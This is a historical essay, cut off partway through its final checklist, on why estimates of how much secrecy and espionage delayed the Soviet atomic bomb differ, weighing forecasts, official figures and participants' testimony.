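# Why it is hard to estimate how long secrecy delayed weapons programs

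## What an estimate of delay has to specify

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The Americans built theirs in the Manhattan Project, a wartime program they shared with Britain and Canada and kept secret from almost everyone else, including their Soviet allies. Several people inside the project passed its findings to Moscow, and historians have wondered ever since how much time those findings saved the Soviet program.

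Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) gives one to two years as the common estimate of the time saved, crediting the upper figure to the historian Richard Rhodes, but adds that nobody can know for sure. The Federation of American Scientists put the time saved at about two years, "according to some estimates".

An estimate of how much time spying saved the Soviet Union compares two dates. The first, the Soviet test of August 1949, is on record. The second is the date the Soviet Union would have tested a bomb without spies in the Manhattan Project. This date is a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened had one thing, here secrecy or a leak, been different. Every estimate of delay contains at least one counterfactual date, which researchers have to argue for because no archive records it.

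### Three histories

Two histories are enough to work out what the spying was worth. Working out what the secrecy was worth takes a third.

Under full publication, American and British scientists go on printing what they find, as physicists mostly did before the war, and their Soviet colleagues read it in the journals. Leaky secrecy is what actually happened: the Americans and British classified their results and spies carried many of them to Moscow anyway. Under leak-free secrecy the rules are the same and no spy gets anything out. Each history has its own date for the first Soviet bomb, and the two quantities that people tend to run together are differences between those dates:

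- Delay bought is the date the program actually succeeded minus the earlier date it would have succeeded had the information been public.
- Delay lost to leaks is the later date the program would have succeeded without espionage minus the date it actually succeeded.

The familiar figure of one to two years is an estimate of the delay lost to leaks. It compares the leaky secrecy of the 1940s with the same secrecy without leaks, rather than with full publication. *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a Carnegie Quarterly article on the work of David Holloway, the leading historian of the Soviet program, makes the same comparison. It reports that, by the best estimates, the Soviets would have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American one. They tested their first bomb in August 1949, so these estimates imply that leaks shortened the delay by somewhere between sixteen months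 and a little over three years, a wider range than the familiar figure.

Knowing how much time espionage saved the Soviets does not establish how long secrecy delayed them, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that without leaks they would have had a bomb in August 1951 instead of August 1949, so espionage saved them two years. If full publication would have given them a bomb in August 1947, secrecy still delayed them by two years despite the spies. But if the spies had already delivered everything that mattered, full publication would also have led to a bomb in August 1949, and secrecy caused no delay.

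Secrecy without leaks would have delayed the Soviets by the sum of the two differences, which in the example is four years in one case and two in the other. The two years that spying saved them equal that delay only if a leak was as useful to them as a publication.

Stolen intelligence about the American bomb mostly did not spread among Soviet scientists as a journal article would have, reaching every physicist in the country at once with the author's name on it. Lavrentii Beria, the secret police chief who ran the Soviet program after the war, suspected that the intelligence was a trap. The historian Alex Wellerstein described the consequences in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alex Wellerstein's Interview* (2013). Beria set separate teams on the same problem without telling them about each other, his officials passed off stolen results as the work of Soviet laboratories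 that nobody had heard of, and only one or two scientists knew where the material came from. The Soviets repeated the American experiments, and Wellerstein was not sure that the spying had saved them much time.

Leaks also take time. Ord estimates that key ideas leaked from the American and British programs roughly two months to two years after the breakthrough, though some took longer. By his account, the Americans worked out in May 1940 that plutonium, then an undiscovered element, should work in a bomb, and the Soviets learned this from spies in March 1943. If the Americans had published the idea, Soviet physicists could have had it nearly three years sooner.

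The Soviets might not have used the information, since the German invasion had stopped almost all their nuclear research for more than a year of that period. The clearest case is the MAUD report, in which a British scientific committee concluded in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway says that a Soviet agent got the report to Moscow by October 1941, when the German army was closing in on the city, and that nobody acted on it. If a London newspaper had printed the report in July, it would have reached the same government during the same emergency. Keeping this report secret may therefore have caused almost no delay, and the leak may have saved the Soviets almost no time.

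Publishing a paper also doesn't guarantee that anyone will read it. An American team published its discovery of neptunium, the element from which plutonium forms, in 1940. Ord notes that the Soviets found the article only three years later, after their spies had pointed them towards plutonium. Yet when Rudolf Peierls published a paper on how much material a bomb would need, after wondering whether he should, two Soviet physicists took it up almost immediately.

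Secrecy can also reveal information. The physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear physics, concluded correctly that there was a secret project, and wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge a Soviet one. Days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government released the Smyth Report, an official account of the American project. Groves, the general in charge, had commissioned it to draw a clear line between what scientists could and could not discuss. The first version included a sentence on a reactor problem that the censors had meant to keep out, and they deleted it from the second. According to Ord, the Soviets compared the two versions sentence by sentence and inferred from the deletion that the problem was important. So the delay from keeping a particular secret can in principle be negative, though nobody seems to think it was negative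 for the program as a whole.

### The route to a bomb and the Soviet dates

These dates are easier to judge if you know the steps in a bomb program. The program first needs uranium. Natural uranium is nearly all uranium-238, with about 0.7 percent of the lighter uranium-235, and it can't be used in a bomb without further processing. The program can either enrich the uranium or use it to make plutonium. Enrichment separates out the uranium-235, which is slow and extremely expensive because the two forms are chemically identical. By Ord's count, it took about 60 percent of the Manhattan Project's budget. To make plutonium, the program runs a nuclear reactor, which turns some of the uranium-238 into plutonium that chemists can then extract. With either material, the program still needs a working bomb design. The design for uranium is fairly simple, but plutonium needs a much harder one, called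 implosion.

Ord charts the requirements for a weapons program using "ands" and "ors". A program needs uranium, a way of making bomb material, and a design, but it can make the material by enriching uranium or by producing plutonium. The "or" matters for estimates of delay because a secret about one route leaves the other open. The Soviets, like the Americans, pursued both. They had no highly enriched uranium until 1951, so their first bomb used plutonium.

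The outline of what they did, from Holloway's interview and from a 1995 review of his book in The New York Review of Books, is short enough to list:

- 28 September 1942: Stalin signs a directive to find out whether a uranium bomb is possible. The physicist Igor Kurchatov soon takes charge of a small research effort, which by Holloway's estimate still has no more than about a thousand people in early 1945.
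- 20 August 1945: two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signs a decree that turns the research into a crash program with first call on the country's resources.
- December 1946: Kurchatov's experimental reactor starts up.
- June 1948: a much larger reactor starts up to make plutonium.
- 29 August 1949: the first test, of a plutonium bomb that follows the American design.

The Soviets were late by their own schedule. Kurchatov had first promised that a bomb would be ready in 1947, and Beria had to write to Stalin to explain that they would miss that date.

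### Five years until what?

In the late 1940s, many American officials, generals and scientists predicted that the Soviets would get the bomb in five years. Michael Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* finds that this agreement meant little, because the forecasters could have had different milestones in mind. They might have meant five years until the Soviets understood how to make a bomb, had a working reactor, were producing bomb material, tested a weapon, held a sizable stockpile, or could deliver a bomb to an American city. Most didn't say which. Nobody can evaluate an estimate without knowing what is being estimated, a difficulty Gordin calls the problem of specification.

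The date from which forecasters counted also shifted. In September 1948 the CIA gave mid-1950 as the earliest date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the probable one. Gordin points out that the first date is five years after the first American explosions and the second is five years after the estimate was written. Wellerstein makes a similar point as a joke, in which people predicted a Soviet bomb in three to five years in 1945, repeated the prediction each year through 1948, and were astonished by the 1949 test because they still expected to wait another three to five.

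Although these were forecasts and an estimate of delay concerns the past, a claim such as "Secrecy delayed them by two years" is missing the same parts.

Most obviously, an estimate has to specify which milestone was delayed. Kurchatov said that a stock of uranium captured in Germany saved a year. Holloway reports this as a year off the first experimental reactor, and Ord as a year off the first plutonium reactor. Neither is a year off the bomb. The first test marks the end of the American monopoly, but the Soviets would have needed a stockpile to fight with the weapon, and that possibly came much later. The Americans had only nine bombs in 1946 and thirteen in 1947, according to Carnegie Quarterly, and the Soviets knew from the spy Klaus Fuchs how few there were. Gordin notes that it suited the Soviets to keep quiet about their 1949 test, since the news might have provoked an attack before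 they had built up an arsenal. A leaked design could easily bring the first test forward without increasing the stockpile two years later, if the size of the stockpile depends on how fast the reactors run.

An estimate also has to specify when each program started. The Soviets took just under seven years counting from the directive of 1942, but four years and nine days counting from the decree of August 1945. Gordin gives the American program three and a half years, while Ord counts six and a half from the discovery of fission (the splitting of the uranium nucleus, on which the bomb depends) and only three of serious commitment. Depending on the start dates chosen, the Soviets took anywhere from over a third less time than the Americans to more than twice as long.

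The choice of starting date determines which effects of secrecy an estimate of delay counts. Secrecy can slow a program that is already running or keep a government from starting one. Ord thinks that one of the most important secrets was that a bomb could be built. Before anyone had built one, a government that funded an attempt risked losing all the money if it turned out not to be enough, which was a good reason to keep the attempt small. An estimate that starts in August 1945 leaves out any effect secrecy had on Soviet ambitions between 1942 and Hiroshima. Starting in 1942 includes that effect, but it also counts three years in which the Soviets had many reasons besides ignorance for not building a bomb.

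The feasibility secret also shows why estimators have to say which information they assume is missing. Even without spies, Stalin would have learned on 6 August 1945 that the bomb worked, because the Americans dropped it on Hiroshima. The Smyth Report would still have come out six days later, describing isotope separation, reactors and plutonium but not implosion. The physicist Jeremy Bernstein writes in *Secrets* that the report's real revelation was how hard the materials were to produce. So before August 1945, "without espionage" means knowing almost nothing about what the Americans were doing, and afterwards it means not knowing what the Smyth Report left out and having some doubt about the rest.

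"Full publication" is also ambiguous. The physicist Niels Bohr and Vannevar Bush, the wartime head of American military research, favored disclosing the history of the bomb's development without the details of manufacture, which would have revealed more than the Smyth Report but less than everything. Some of what the Americans knew would have been hard to publish even if they had wanted to. In the comments under his blog post *Why spy?*, Wellerstein (2015) explains that the better-informed generals thought the science was open to anyone, but the tricks of the trade and the industrial know-how would be laborious to reinvent. Written documents convey some of that know-how. An estimate of the delay caused by secrecy needs to specify a set of documents, who gets to read them, and when.

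Materials are hard to classify. During the war General Groves arranged to buy up the world's known uranium, and Gordin puts the share he controlled at 97 percent. The purchases were among the most closely guarded secrets of the time, but they also restricted the supply of ore, and the Soviet Union would still have been short of it even with a complete set of American technical papers. If the full-publication history also cancels Groves's contracts, the resulting delay combines the effects of secrecy and procurement, and nobody should quote it as the value of keeping information from a rival. It seems better to separate the two. Bernstein thinks that the information for a bomb has been in circulation for a long time, that the material is much harder to get, and that controlling the weapons therefore depends on controlling the material. People who agree with him might attribute a long delay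 to the two policies together but only a short one to secrecy.

An estimate in years can also leave out the extra labor that secrecy made necessary. The generals in Wellerstein's account wanted secrecy to make the bomb take longer and cost more, and never expected it to deny anyone the bomb for good. A determined government can keep to its schedule by putting more people to work. By 1951 the Soviet program employed over 600,000 people, according to official figures that Holloway cites, in a country that had lost 26 or 27 million in the war. If secrecy made some of that labor necessary and the test still took place on schedule, the delay is zero even though secrecy increased the work required.

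### Why a saved year can vanish

Suppose an estimate measures the time from the 1942 directive to the first test, considers only secrecy about technical information, and leaves Groves's contracts in place. A document that saved Kurchatov's scientists a year of work still would not necessarily have brought the test forward by a year, because the tasks in a large project run side by side. The finish date depends on the longest chain of tasks in which each has to wait for the one before. Project planners call this chain the critical path, and a step on it is a pace-setting step. Shortening a pace-setting step brings the finish forward, at least until another chain becomes the longest. Every other step has slack, which is the amount of time it can slip before it delays the whole project.

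How much delay secrecy about a bomb design would cause depends on the slack in the design work, meaning how far it could slip without holding up the test. According to the review in The New York Review of Books, Fuchs had supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb by June 1945, but the Soviet reactor that would make the plutonium did not start until June 1948. If Soviet designers had received nothing and had needed two extra years to reach the same point, they might have done that work while the reactor was being built, and the test could have taken place on the same day. If they had needed five extra years, the test would have been delayed by five years minus the slack. The slack was certainly less than three years, since Yulii Khariton, who led the design work, and his colleagues used part of the time to check Fuchs's description and build from it. An estimate of how much time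 the description saved has to specify how much less. Wellerstein's remark that most of the work in making a nuclear weapon lies in making the material suggests that plutonium production, rather than design, may have set the date of the test.

The other mistake is to see a program speed up after some piece of news and credit the news. A confounder is another cause that changed at the same time and could explain the same result, and the Soviet case has several from August 1945. The United States destroyed Hiroshima on the 6th, the Smyth Report came out on the 12th, the war ended on the 15th, and Stalin signed his decree on the 20th. The program grew enormously from then on. Possible causes include the information in the report, the proof that the bomb worked, the American monopoly that Stalin now had to break, and the peace, which began to free scientists, factories and railways for other work.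 We can't tell from the dates alone how much each contributed.

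## Where the published numbers come from: forecasts and participants' accounts

Many people have offered figures despite the difficulty. During the four years of their nuclear monopoly, Americans forecast when it would end, and the gap between those forecasts and the first Soviet test looks like a measure of how much time spies saved the Soviet program. Officials in Washington gave their own figures after the test, and veterans of the Soviet program gave theirs four decades later.

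Forecasts can supply the missing counterfactual date only if the forecasters were right about everything other than the spying. The spying was itself a secret, and according to Gordin none of the best-known American forecasts explicitly allowed for it. Someone who predicted in 1946 that the Soviets would have a bomb in 1951 was therefore unintentionally predicting when they would have one if nobody leaked anything. The delay lost to leaks would be the time between the actual test and the predicted date.

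### What the Americans predicted

General Groves had better access to the secrets of the Manhattan Project than anyone, and in the autumn of 1945 he gave three estimates in three months. Gordin has collected them:

- In September he told the War Department that the Soviets would need three years for the science, given efficient administration and German scientists, and five years of major effort for the industry. At a normal peacetime pace they would need seven to ten years.
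- In October he told the House of Representatives that a great power with "no particular ideas" to start from would need five to twenty years, depending on how hard it tried and how little it worried about security.
- In November he told the Senate that the Soviets, if they worked in complete secrecy, would probably need fifteen to twenty years, and more likely twenty.

These estimates contradict each other less than they seem to, because each depends on a different condition. Stalin did order a major effort, so the September estimate is the relevant one, but it can be read in two ways. Groves was predicting a bomb in the autumn of 1950, a year later than the Soviets actually had one, if the scientific and industrial work could proceed side by side, or in 1953 if the industrial work had to wait for the science. Gordin treats the whole statement as an estimate of ten years. The November estimate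 was wrong on any reading, since the Soviets worked in about as much secrecy as a country can manage and took four years.

Groves thought little of Soviet industry, and the companies that had built his plants encouraged this view. *Industrial Hubris* (Houghton 2014) describes a call he made on 21 May 1945 to G. W. Read, a senior official at DuPont, the chemical company that had built the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington. DuPont had experience building an ammonia plant in Moscow, and Read said the Soviet mechanics there were so poor that they let machinery "pound itself to death". He thought the Soviets would not live long enough to build a Hanford, even with the exact blueprints.

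Eleven days later, four executives spoke to the Interim Committee, a group of American leaders who met that summer to discuss postwar nuclear policy. Walter Carpenter, DuPont's president, said the Soviets would need at least four or five years to build a plant like Hanford, assuming they already had the basic plans. George Bucher of Westinghouse thought that with captured German scientists, the Soviets might have a pilot plant for one method of enriching uranium in nine months, but would need at least three years to get a full plant running. James Rafferty of Union Carbide estimated they would need ten years to build a plant for another method, gaseous diffusion, without American know-how. James White of Tennessee Eastman doubted they could make precise enough equipment at all.

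These men knew in detail what it took to build such a plant in the United States, where DuPont had relied on 10,000 to 15,000 other companies, but they knew far less about the Soviet Union. The only direct experience Houghton reports is the ammonia plant. Their estimates were also for separate plants, so Rafferty's ten years for gaseous diffusion did not indicate how soon the Soviets could test a plutonium weapon. The Soviet plutonium reactor started up in June 1948, three years after the meeting, though it was a single reactor rather than a full complex like Hanford.

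That same month Groves told readers of the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviets could not have built a bomb within ten years even if the Americans had sent them the project's "complete blueprints" on the day Japan surrendered. The drawings for Oak Ridge, the uranium enrichment site in Tennessee, would have weighed more than 230 tons. Taken literally, Groves's claim meant that no amount of espionage could have given the Soviets a bomb before 1955. Houghton calls the mistake mirror-imaging, the assumption that the Soviets would do everything as the Americans had.

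Many of the physicists expected a Soviet bomb sooner. They had met their leading Soviet colleagues before the war and thought them capable. Leo Szilard told Congress in October 1945 that it might take six years. In 1946, Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz published an article that compared the Soviet Union and five other candidates by how much they had to gain from a bomb, the quality of their scientists and technology, their starting point and their access to uranium. They estimated five years, or about 1951.

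The CIA's forecasts of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb became less accurate over time. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005) traces them from October 1946, when analysts gave a range of 1950 to 1953. In December 1947 they thought a bomb before 1953 doubtful and one before 1951 almost impossible. By July 1948 they had settled on mid-1953 as the most probable date, and they repeated this in a report of 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test.

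### What subtracting the dates would measure

If the difference between a forecast and the actual date measured the spies' contribution, it should be roughly the same for every forecast. The table shows this difference for several forecasts that Gordin and Steury report.

| Forecast | Predicted date | Time the spies would have saved |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Arthur Vandenberg, December 1945 | December 1947 | minus 20 months |
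| CIA worst case, June 1947 | January 1950 | 4 months |
| British Joint Intelligence Committee | January 1951 | 16 months |
| Bethe and Seitz, 1946 | about 1951 | about 2 years |
| CIA "most probable" date, July 1948 | mid-1953 | nearly 4 years |
| Groves, November 1945 | 1960 to 1965 | 11 to 16 years |

On Vandenberg's forecast the spies held the Soviets up by the better part of two years. Nobody believes that, or that they saved sixteen years. The subtraction goes wrong because the difference has two parts:

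forecast date − actual date = (forecast date − date without leaks) + (date without leaks − actual date)

The first part on the right is the forecaster's error about everything except the leaks, and the second is the delay lost to leaks. We know only their sum, and we can't use a forecast to divide it between them.

In the CIA's case the first part was probably large, because its analysts badly underestimated the Soviet uranium supply. They relied on prewar geological surveys for the size of Soviet reserves and had no direct evidence of the deposits that the Soviets were mining in the Urals by 1946. In January 1947 an informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping thirty tons a month of very pure calcium, which is useful for making uranium metal. The United States made three to five tons of it a year. The shipments implied production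 of up to sixty tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts noticed that this was far more than the known reserves could support, but they trusted the surveys.

If the CIA's analysts had believed their informant, they would presumably have forecast an earlier bomb, and the figure of nearly four years in the table would have been smaller even though the spies had done nothing different. Steury also lists espionage as one of several things the CIA failed to allow for when it used the American project as its timetable. The others were information the Americans had published since the war, the German scientists who went to work in the Soviet Union, and the certainty that a bomb was possible. The analysts did consider espionage, but judged that the shortage of rich ore cancelled out whatever the spies and the Germans could contribute.

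Bethe and Seitz's forecast was off by about two years, which is also the familiar estimate of how much time espionage saved. But they could have been wrong by that much for reasons unrelated to spying, so the agreement is weak evidence at best. A forecast is more useful as a baseline. It records what a well-informed person expected and on what assumptions, so a later estimator can replace the assumptions that proved false and see how far the date moves. Groves's September estimate can be used this way because he stated some of his conditions, but the assumptions behind his November estimate of twenty years would all have to be reconstructed.

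### Why the insiders guessed long

Gordin noticed that people with more access to American secrets tended to predict that the Soviets would take longer to build a bomb, and were further from the truth than people with less access. Arthur Compton, who had run the Chicago laboratory that built the first reactor, said in 1948 that the Soviets would need at least four more years and that 1970 wouldn't surprise him. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, wrote the same year that they would not have one "for a long time to come". He admitted in 1954 that this had been a bad guess. Vandenberg, who had no part in the project, first estimated two years, but within six months he had raised his estimate to five, like everybody else.

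The pattern is rough, since Bethe had led a division at Los Alamos and still guessed short, but there are good reasons to expect it. Groves knew about his near-monopoly of uranium, and few outsiders did. It did slow the Soviets down, so he was right to make his estimate longer because of it, but he made it much too long. He also knew how hard it had been to build the plants. A physicist who thought of the bomb as a problem in physics, which was the easier part, had less reason to expect the Soviets to take long.

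Almost everything Groves knew was about the American side. Gordin reports that the United States had no agents on the ground in the Soviet Union. Someone who knows exactly how a program overcame its difficulties is well placed to estimate how long it would take to repeat the work, but may be no better than a newspaper reader at estimating how long somebody else would take. Groves also knew more than the other forecasters about Soviet spying on his project, but seems not to have taken it into account.

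Gordin thinks the physicists' forecast came closer than Groves's for reasons they hadn't predicted, not because they had the better argument. The shortage of uranium, the ruined industry and the needs of a hungry population all held the Soviets back, as Groves had said they would. But neither Groves nor anyone else accounted for Stalin's ability to direct the whole economy towards the bomb, whatever the harm to the population, and to take factories from Eastern Europe when Soviet ones were inadequate. In Gordin's account, terror could speed up almost everything except the physics, so the time the physics needed determined how long the program took.

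Estimates reflected interests as well as knowledge, and the Air Force and Navy could each find data to support the estimates they preferred. Gordin notes that the newly created Air Force, which would deliver the American bombs, favored short estimates, while the Navy, which may have feared for its place in a world of atomic weapons, favored long ones.

### Two figures from Washington

Klaus Fuchs confessed to the British in January 1950. That November Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, which by then ran the American program, told an American magazine that Fuchs had sped up Soviet work on the bomb by between one and two years. The Wanganui Chronicle, a New Zealand newspaper, reported his estimate the next day in *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (1950).

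The newspaper reports why Dean was alarmed, but not how he arrived at the figure. His reason was that only about 150 people in the United States would know how to make the bomb, and Fuchs had known all about it. Dean had the files of the project Fuchs had worked on, so he could work out what Fuchs might have handed over. But to convert that into a number of years, he would have needed to know what the Soviets had already found for themselves and what they were waiting for, and no American knew that in 1950. Most of the spying had happened while the army was in charge, so a high figure did his commission little harm, and it offered a less embarrassing explanation for the early Soviet test than bad forecasting. It is not known whether this influenced him.

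The next figure came from Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, whose *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951) puts the time saved at "18 months as a minimum". Later accounts often leave out "as a minimum". The committee's staff wrote the report at the chairman's request, using only unclassified material. They credited the saving to four men together: Fuchs; Bruno Pontecorvo, a physicist who had worked on reactors in Canada and fled to the Soviet Union in 1950; Allan Nunn May, a British physicist; and David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos.

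Unlike Dean in the newspaper report, the staff gave some reasoning. The Americans had built three plants to enrich uranium by three different methods because they couldn't tell in advance which would work best. Gaseous diffusion turned out to be far superior, and Fuchs had helped to develop it, so the Soviets could skip the costly work on less effective methods. The staff used an analogy to express the benefit as a length of time. If the United States had known early in the war what the Soviets learned from spies by the end of 1945, its own program would "today be at least 18 months ahead" of where it was.

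The analogy assumes the eighteen-month figure, and nothing in the report explains why the Americans would have gained eighteen months rather than six or thirty. The analogy also imagines giving the information to a country with plenty of uranium ore and intact factories, where a lack of scientific results may well have been what was holding up the work. The Soviets got the same results in 1945 with little ore and a wrecked economy, so other shortages could have delayed them however much they knew.

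The example of the three enrichment plants doesn't fit the first test either. That bomb used plutonium, so whatever Fuchs saved the Soviets on gaseous diffusion helped only with later bombs. This is less of an error than it looks, because the staff wrote that spies had advanced the Soviet "program", by which they meant a greater ability to mount an atomic attack if war came. They had an arsenal in mind, so people who quote the eighteen months as the amount by which spies brought forward the test of August 1949 are applying the figure to a different milestone.

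The contributions of some of the four are also less certain than the total suggests. The staff admitted that they did not know whether Pontecorvo had spied at all before he fled, and ranked him second to Fuchs largely because everything he knew was now available in Moscow. If the Soviets first got that knowledge when he fled, it reached them a year after they had tested their bomb. The list also leaves out two other spies at Los Alamos. Carr (2020), in *Oscar Seborer*, names them as Theodore Hall and Oscar Seborer, an electrical technician whom historians identified only in 2019. Carr, who writes for the laboratory, thinks that what Seborer could have stolen was minor compared with what Fuchs gave away, so leaving Seborer out may not matter much.

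The committee had its own reputation to consider. Its staff opened the report by stating that, as far as anyone knew, nobody had breached American defenses against espionage since mid-1946, the year Congress created the committee. They then explained how the army and the British had let the spies in. They could call the damage enormous without blaming their employers, and wrote that Fuchs alone had done more damage than any other spy in the history of nations.

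Dean's range and the committee's minimum may not be independent estimates. Eighteen months is the midpoint of one to two years, and the committee published it five months after Dean, who headed the agency it oversaw, had given his range to a magazine. The committee's staff left no calculation that would show whether they reached the number independently.

### The designer's two or three years

In Communist times the Soviet authorities maintained that their scientists had done all the work without help from intelligence, so nobody on the Soviet side could publish a figure for the time espionage had saved. Sagdeev (1993), in *Атомный шпионаж и договор о нераспространении ядерного оружия* ("Atomic Espionage and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty"), dates the first authoritative figure to the evening of 19 November 1992, when the presenter of a Russian television program on the making of the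 bomb said that Fuchs had shortened the work by at least two years. Sagdeev, a physicist who had worked briefly at the weapons laboratory Arzamas-16 in the 1950s, took the statement as coming straight from that laboratory.

Yulii Khariton, who had led the laboratory from its beginning, appeared in the same program. At 89, he told a British newspaper that the stolen plans "brought forward our explosion by two or three years" (Higgins, *Cambridge man who led the Russian race for the bomb*).

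Khariton was better placed than any other witness who gave a number. He saw the sketches of the American bomb in the summer of 1945, though without all the calculations, and ran the team that copied it. But according to Scientific Russia's *29 августа 1949 года испытали советскую ядерную бомбу*, an anniversary article on the test, he could read only selected pages of the intelligence. Nobody told him where they came from, and he first heard of Fuchs when the British arrested him. Khariton could judge how much time the drawings saved his designers, but he was less able to judge whether the date of the test depended on their work.

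His interests make the figure more credible. He told Higgins that he was talking partly out of anger at former KGB officers, who were boasting that spies were responsible for the hydrogen bomb too. That anger gave him good reason to understate the spies' contribution, yet he gave a larger figure than Dean had. The concession may also have been tactical, since being generous about the first bomb made it easier to insist that the hydrogen bomb was entirely Soviet. But he went further than tactics required. Carr quotes him writing that the whole Soviet people should be deeply grateful to Fuchs, and he told Higgins that he regretted never having thanked Fuchs in person.

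Khariton didn't explain how he arrived at two or three years, but the interview contains a likely explanation. His team had been working on its own design when the order came to copy the American bomb. They returned to their design afterwards and tested it in 1951, two years after the first Soviet test. Khariton may have reasoned that without the American plans, this design would have been the first Soviet bomb and would have been ready in 1951, which gives a difference of two years. The comparison is informative but has errors in both directions. The team might have finished its own design sooner if it had not spent years on the American one, but it also developed that design using what it had learned from a successful test. Khariton also suggested that plutonium was so scarce between the two tests that the country had no bombs. If so, a finished design might have had to wait for material.

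Khariton seems to take the other side in *The Khariton version*, an article he wrote with the physicist Yuri Smirnov for the May 1993 *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Khariton and Smirnov (1993) refute the claim that Soviet intelligence rather than Soviet physicists was responsible for the first Soviet bomb. A companion article, *Soviet scientists speak out* (1993), describes a lecture in which they pointed to the work that Soviet nuclear physicists had done before 1941.

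The article and the interview are compatible, because the article is about who deserves credit and the interview is about how much time was saved. Spies could have saved Khariton's team three years even if the team still had to understand the drawings, check them and build the bomb. In *The role of intelligence in the creation of the first samples*, Zhang treats both the Soviet effort and foreign information as essential to the success. That division of credit seems fair, but it doesn't make it any clearer when the team would have succeeded without espionage.

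### The spies' side

The argument over credit was bitter. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, says the underlying question was whether Russian science had achieved something real or whether the country could only ever catch up by stealing and borrowing from the West.

Sagdeev thinks that the intelligence officers wanted recognition as the real heroes of the Soviet atomic miracle. Anatoly Yatskov had run the Soviet spy network in New York and helped send the drawings of the first American bomb to Moscow. Sagdeev points out that Yatskov received a single military order for this, while Kurchatov, Khariton and another leading physicist each became Hero of Socialist Labor three times. Yatskov went public after the Soviet Union collapsed, when its secret service needed a better reputation. In October 1992, *How Soviets Stole U.S. Atom Secrets* (Dobbs, 1992) reported that a former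 agent had revealed a previously unknown spy. At about the same time, the former KGB gave historians of science some three hundred secret documents from 1942 to 1949. Sagdeev also describes an uglier campaign in the ultranationalist press, whose writers argued that brave Russian spies had saved the country and that the physicists, being Jewish, were incapable of true patriotism.

Colonel Vladimir Barkovsky made the veterans' case in the same issue of the *Bulletin* as Khariton and Smirnov. In *Dividing the glory of the fathers* (1993), a journalist from the newspaper *Izvestia* set out unpublished material that Barkovsky had given him, but declined to take sides. Barkovsky took part in some of this history. Reed and Kramish, who reported on a 1996 conference of Soviet veterans, place him in the chain that obtained the British MAUD report in 1941. They add that he could claim no credit for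 Fuchs, who belonged to military intelligence, a separate service. The contribution they can tie to Barkovsky is therefore the MAUD report, which reached Moscow but, on Holloway's account, prompted nobody to act. An intelligence officer doesn't know whether anyone used the material he sent unless someone tells him.

Pavel Sudoplatov, a former secret police general, made the most spectacular claims. In his 1994 memoir he alleged that Oppenheimer, Szilard and Enrico Fermi had knowingly helped to place Soviet agents in their laboratories, and that Niels Bohr had helped to correct a fault in a Soviet reactor, which would have sped up work on the Soviet bomb. The Los Angeles Times (1994) wrote that he "seemingly ought to know", because he had directed atomic intelligence during the war.

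Sudoplatov's chapter on atomic spies turned out to be unreliable. The Federation of American Scientists published a long critique of it. The committee he claimed to have served from 1942 did not exist until 1945, and he was apparently running guerrilla operations behind German lines during the spies' most successful years. He described information from Szilard's work at Los Alamos, where Szilard never worked. The Soviet physicist who questioned Bohr had complained in a published account that Bohr told him only what was already in print. Sudoplatov's American co-authors said they had warned him and his son that the book wouldn't sell in the West unless it included more names that Western readers knew.

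Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, which inherited the KGB's foreign operations, also disowned the book. It said in May 1994 that Sudoplatov had access to atomic matters for only twelve months, from September 1945 to October 1946, and that his department had no direct contact with the agents. KGB officials had by then signed a contract for their own book on atomic spying, so the statement may not have been disinterested, even though it rejected a story that flattered Soviet intelligence.

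A statement by the service's deputy head, Vyacheslav Trubnikov, is harder to explain by self-interest, because he was telling the public that his service had mattered less than its veterans claimed. In The Moscow Times' *Ex KGB*, the service acknowledges that Soviet scientists used foreign intelligence, but Trubnikov insists that the physicists did most of the work. He gave no figure, but said that nobody could simply look at a bomb and copy it, and that Soviet science could not have understood what the spies sent if it had not been close to the answer. He was also rebutting a newspaper story about Bohr, however, and playing down the stolen material may have helped him do that.

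### Who could have known

Anyone who wanted to say how much time the intelligence saved would have had to see both what the spies delivered and what Soviet scientists were finding for themselves. Sagdeev reports that only Stalin, Beria and Kurchatov had unrestricted access to the intelligence as it came in. None of the three is the source of any of these figures. (Kurchatov's remark about saving a year concerned captured uranium.)

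Kurchatov used the material partly to check his own scientists' work. In a story that circulated among the project's leading scientists, theorists would bring him a finished calculation for the first Soviet reactor, and he would compare the final formulas with the American results in his safe, then tell them they had made a mistake and had to start again. The story may be embellished, but it illustrates why the physicists' memories are a poor guide. Because nobody told the theorists what was in the safe, they would have remembered finding the right answer themselves and could not have said how long they would have gone on with the wrong one.

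Other scientists saw the part of the material that concerned their own work. Kurchatov's colleague Lev Artsimovich saw the American data on electromagnetic separation, a method of enriching uranium. Sagdeev reports that Artsimovich thought American information had shortened the work on the bomb by about a year. This is the lowest of the participants' figures, but Artsimovich's own branch of the project supplied nothing for the plutonium bomb of 1949. He may have known more than his official access allowed, but readers cannot tell whether he did.

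So the scientists, even when they were being honest, probably tended to underestimate how much the spies contributed, and the spies probably tended to overestimate it. These two errors may not be the same size, so the truth isn't necessarily halfway between the two accounts.

### How to weigh a witness

Someone who has collected figures like these can work through them in the following order.

1. Write down exactly what each witness was estimating. Dean spoke of Fuchs alone, the Joint Committee's staff of four men and a whole weapons program, and Khariton of the first explosion. Set aside any statement about credit, however authoritative, because it contains no date.

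2. Ask which side of the transfer the witness could see. Dean and Yatskov knew what left the United States. Khariton knew what happened to some of it on arrival, in one laboratory. Trust each of them about the part that he saw, and treat his total in years as an opinion.

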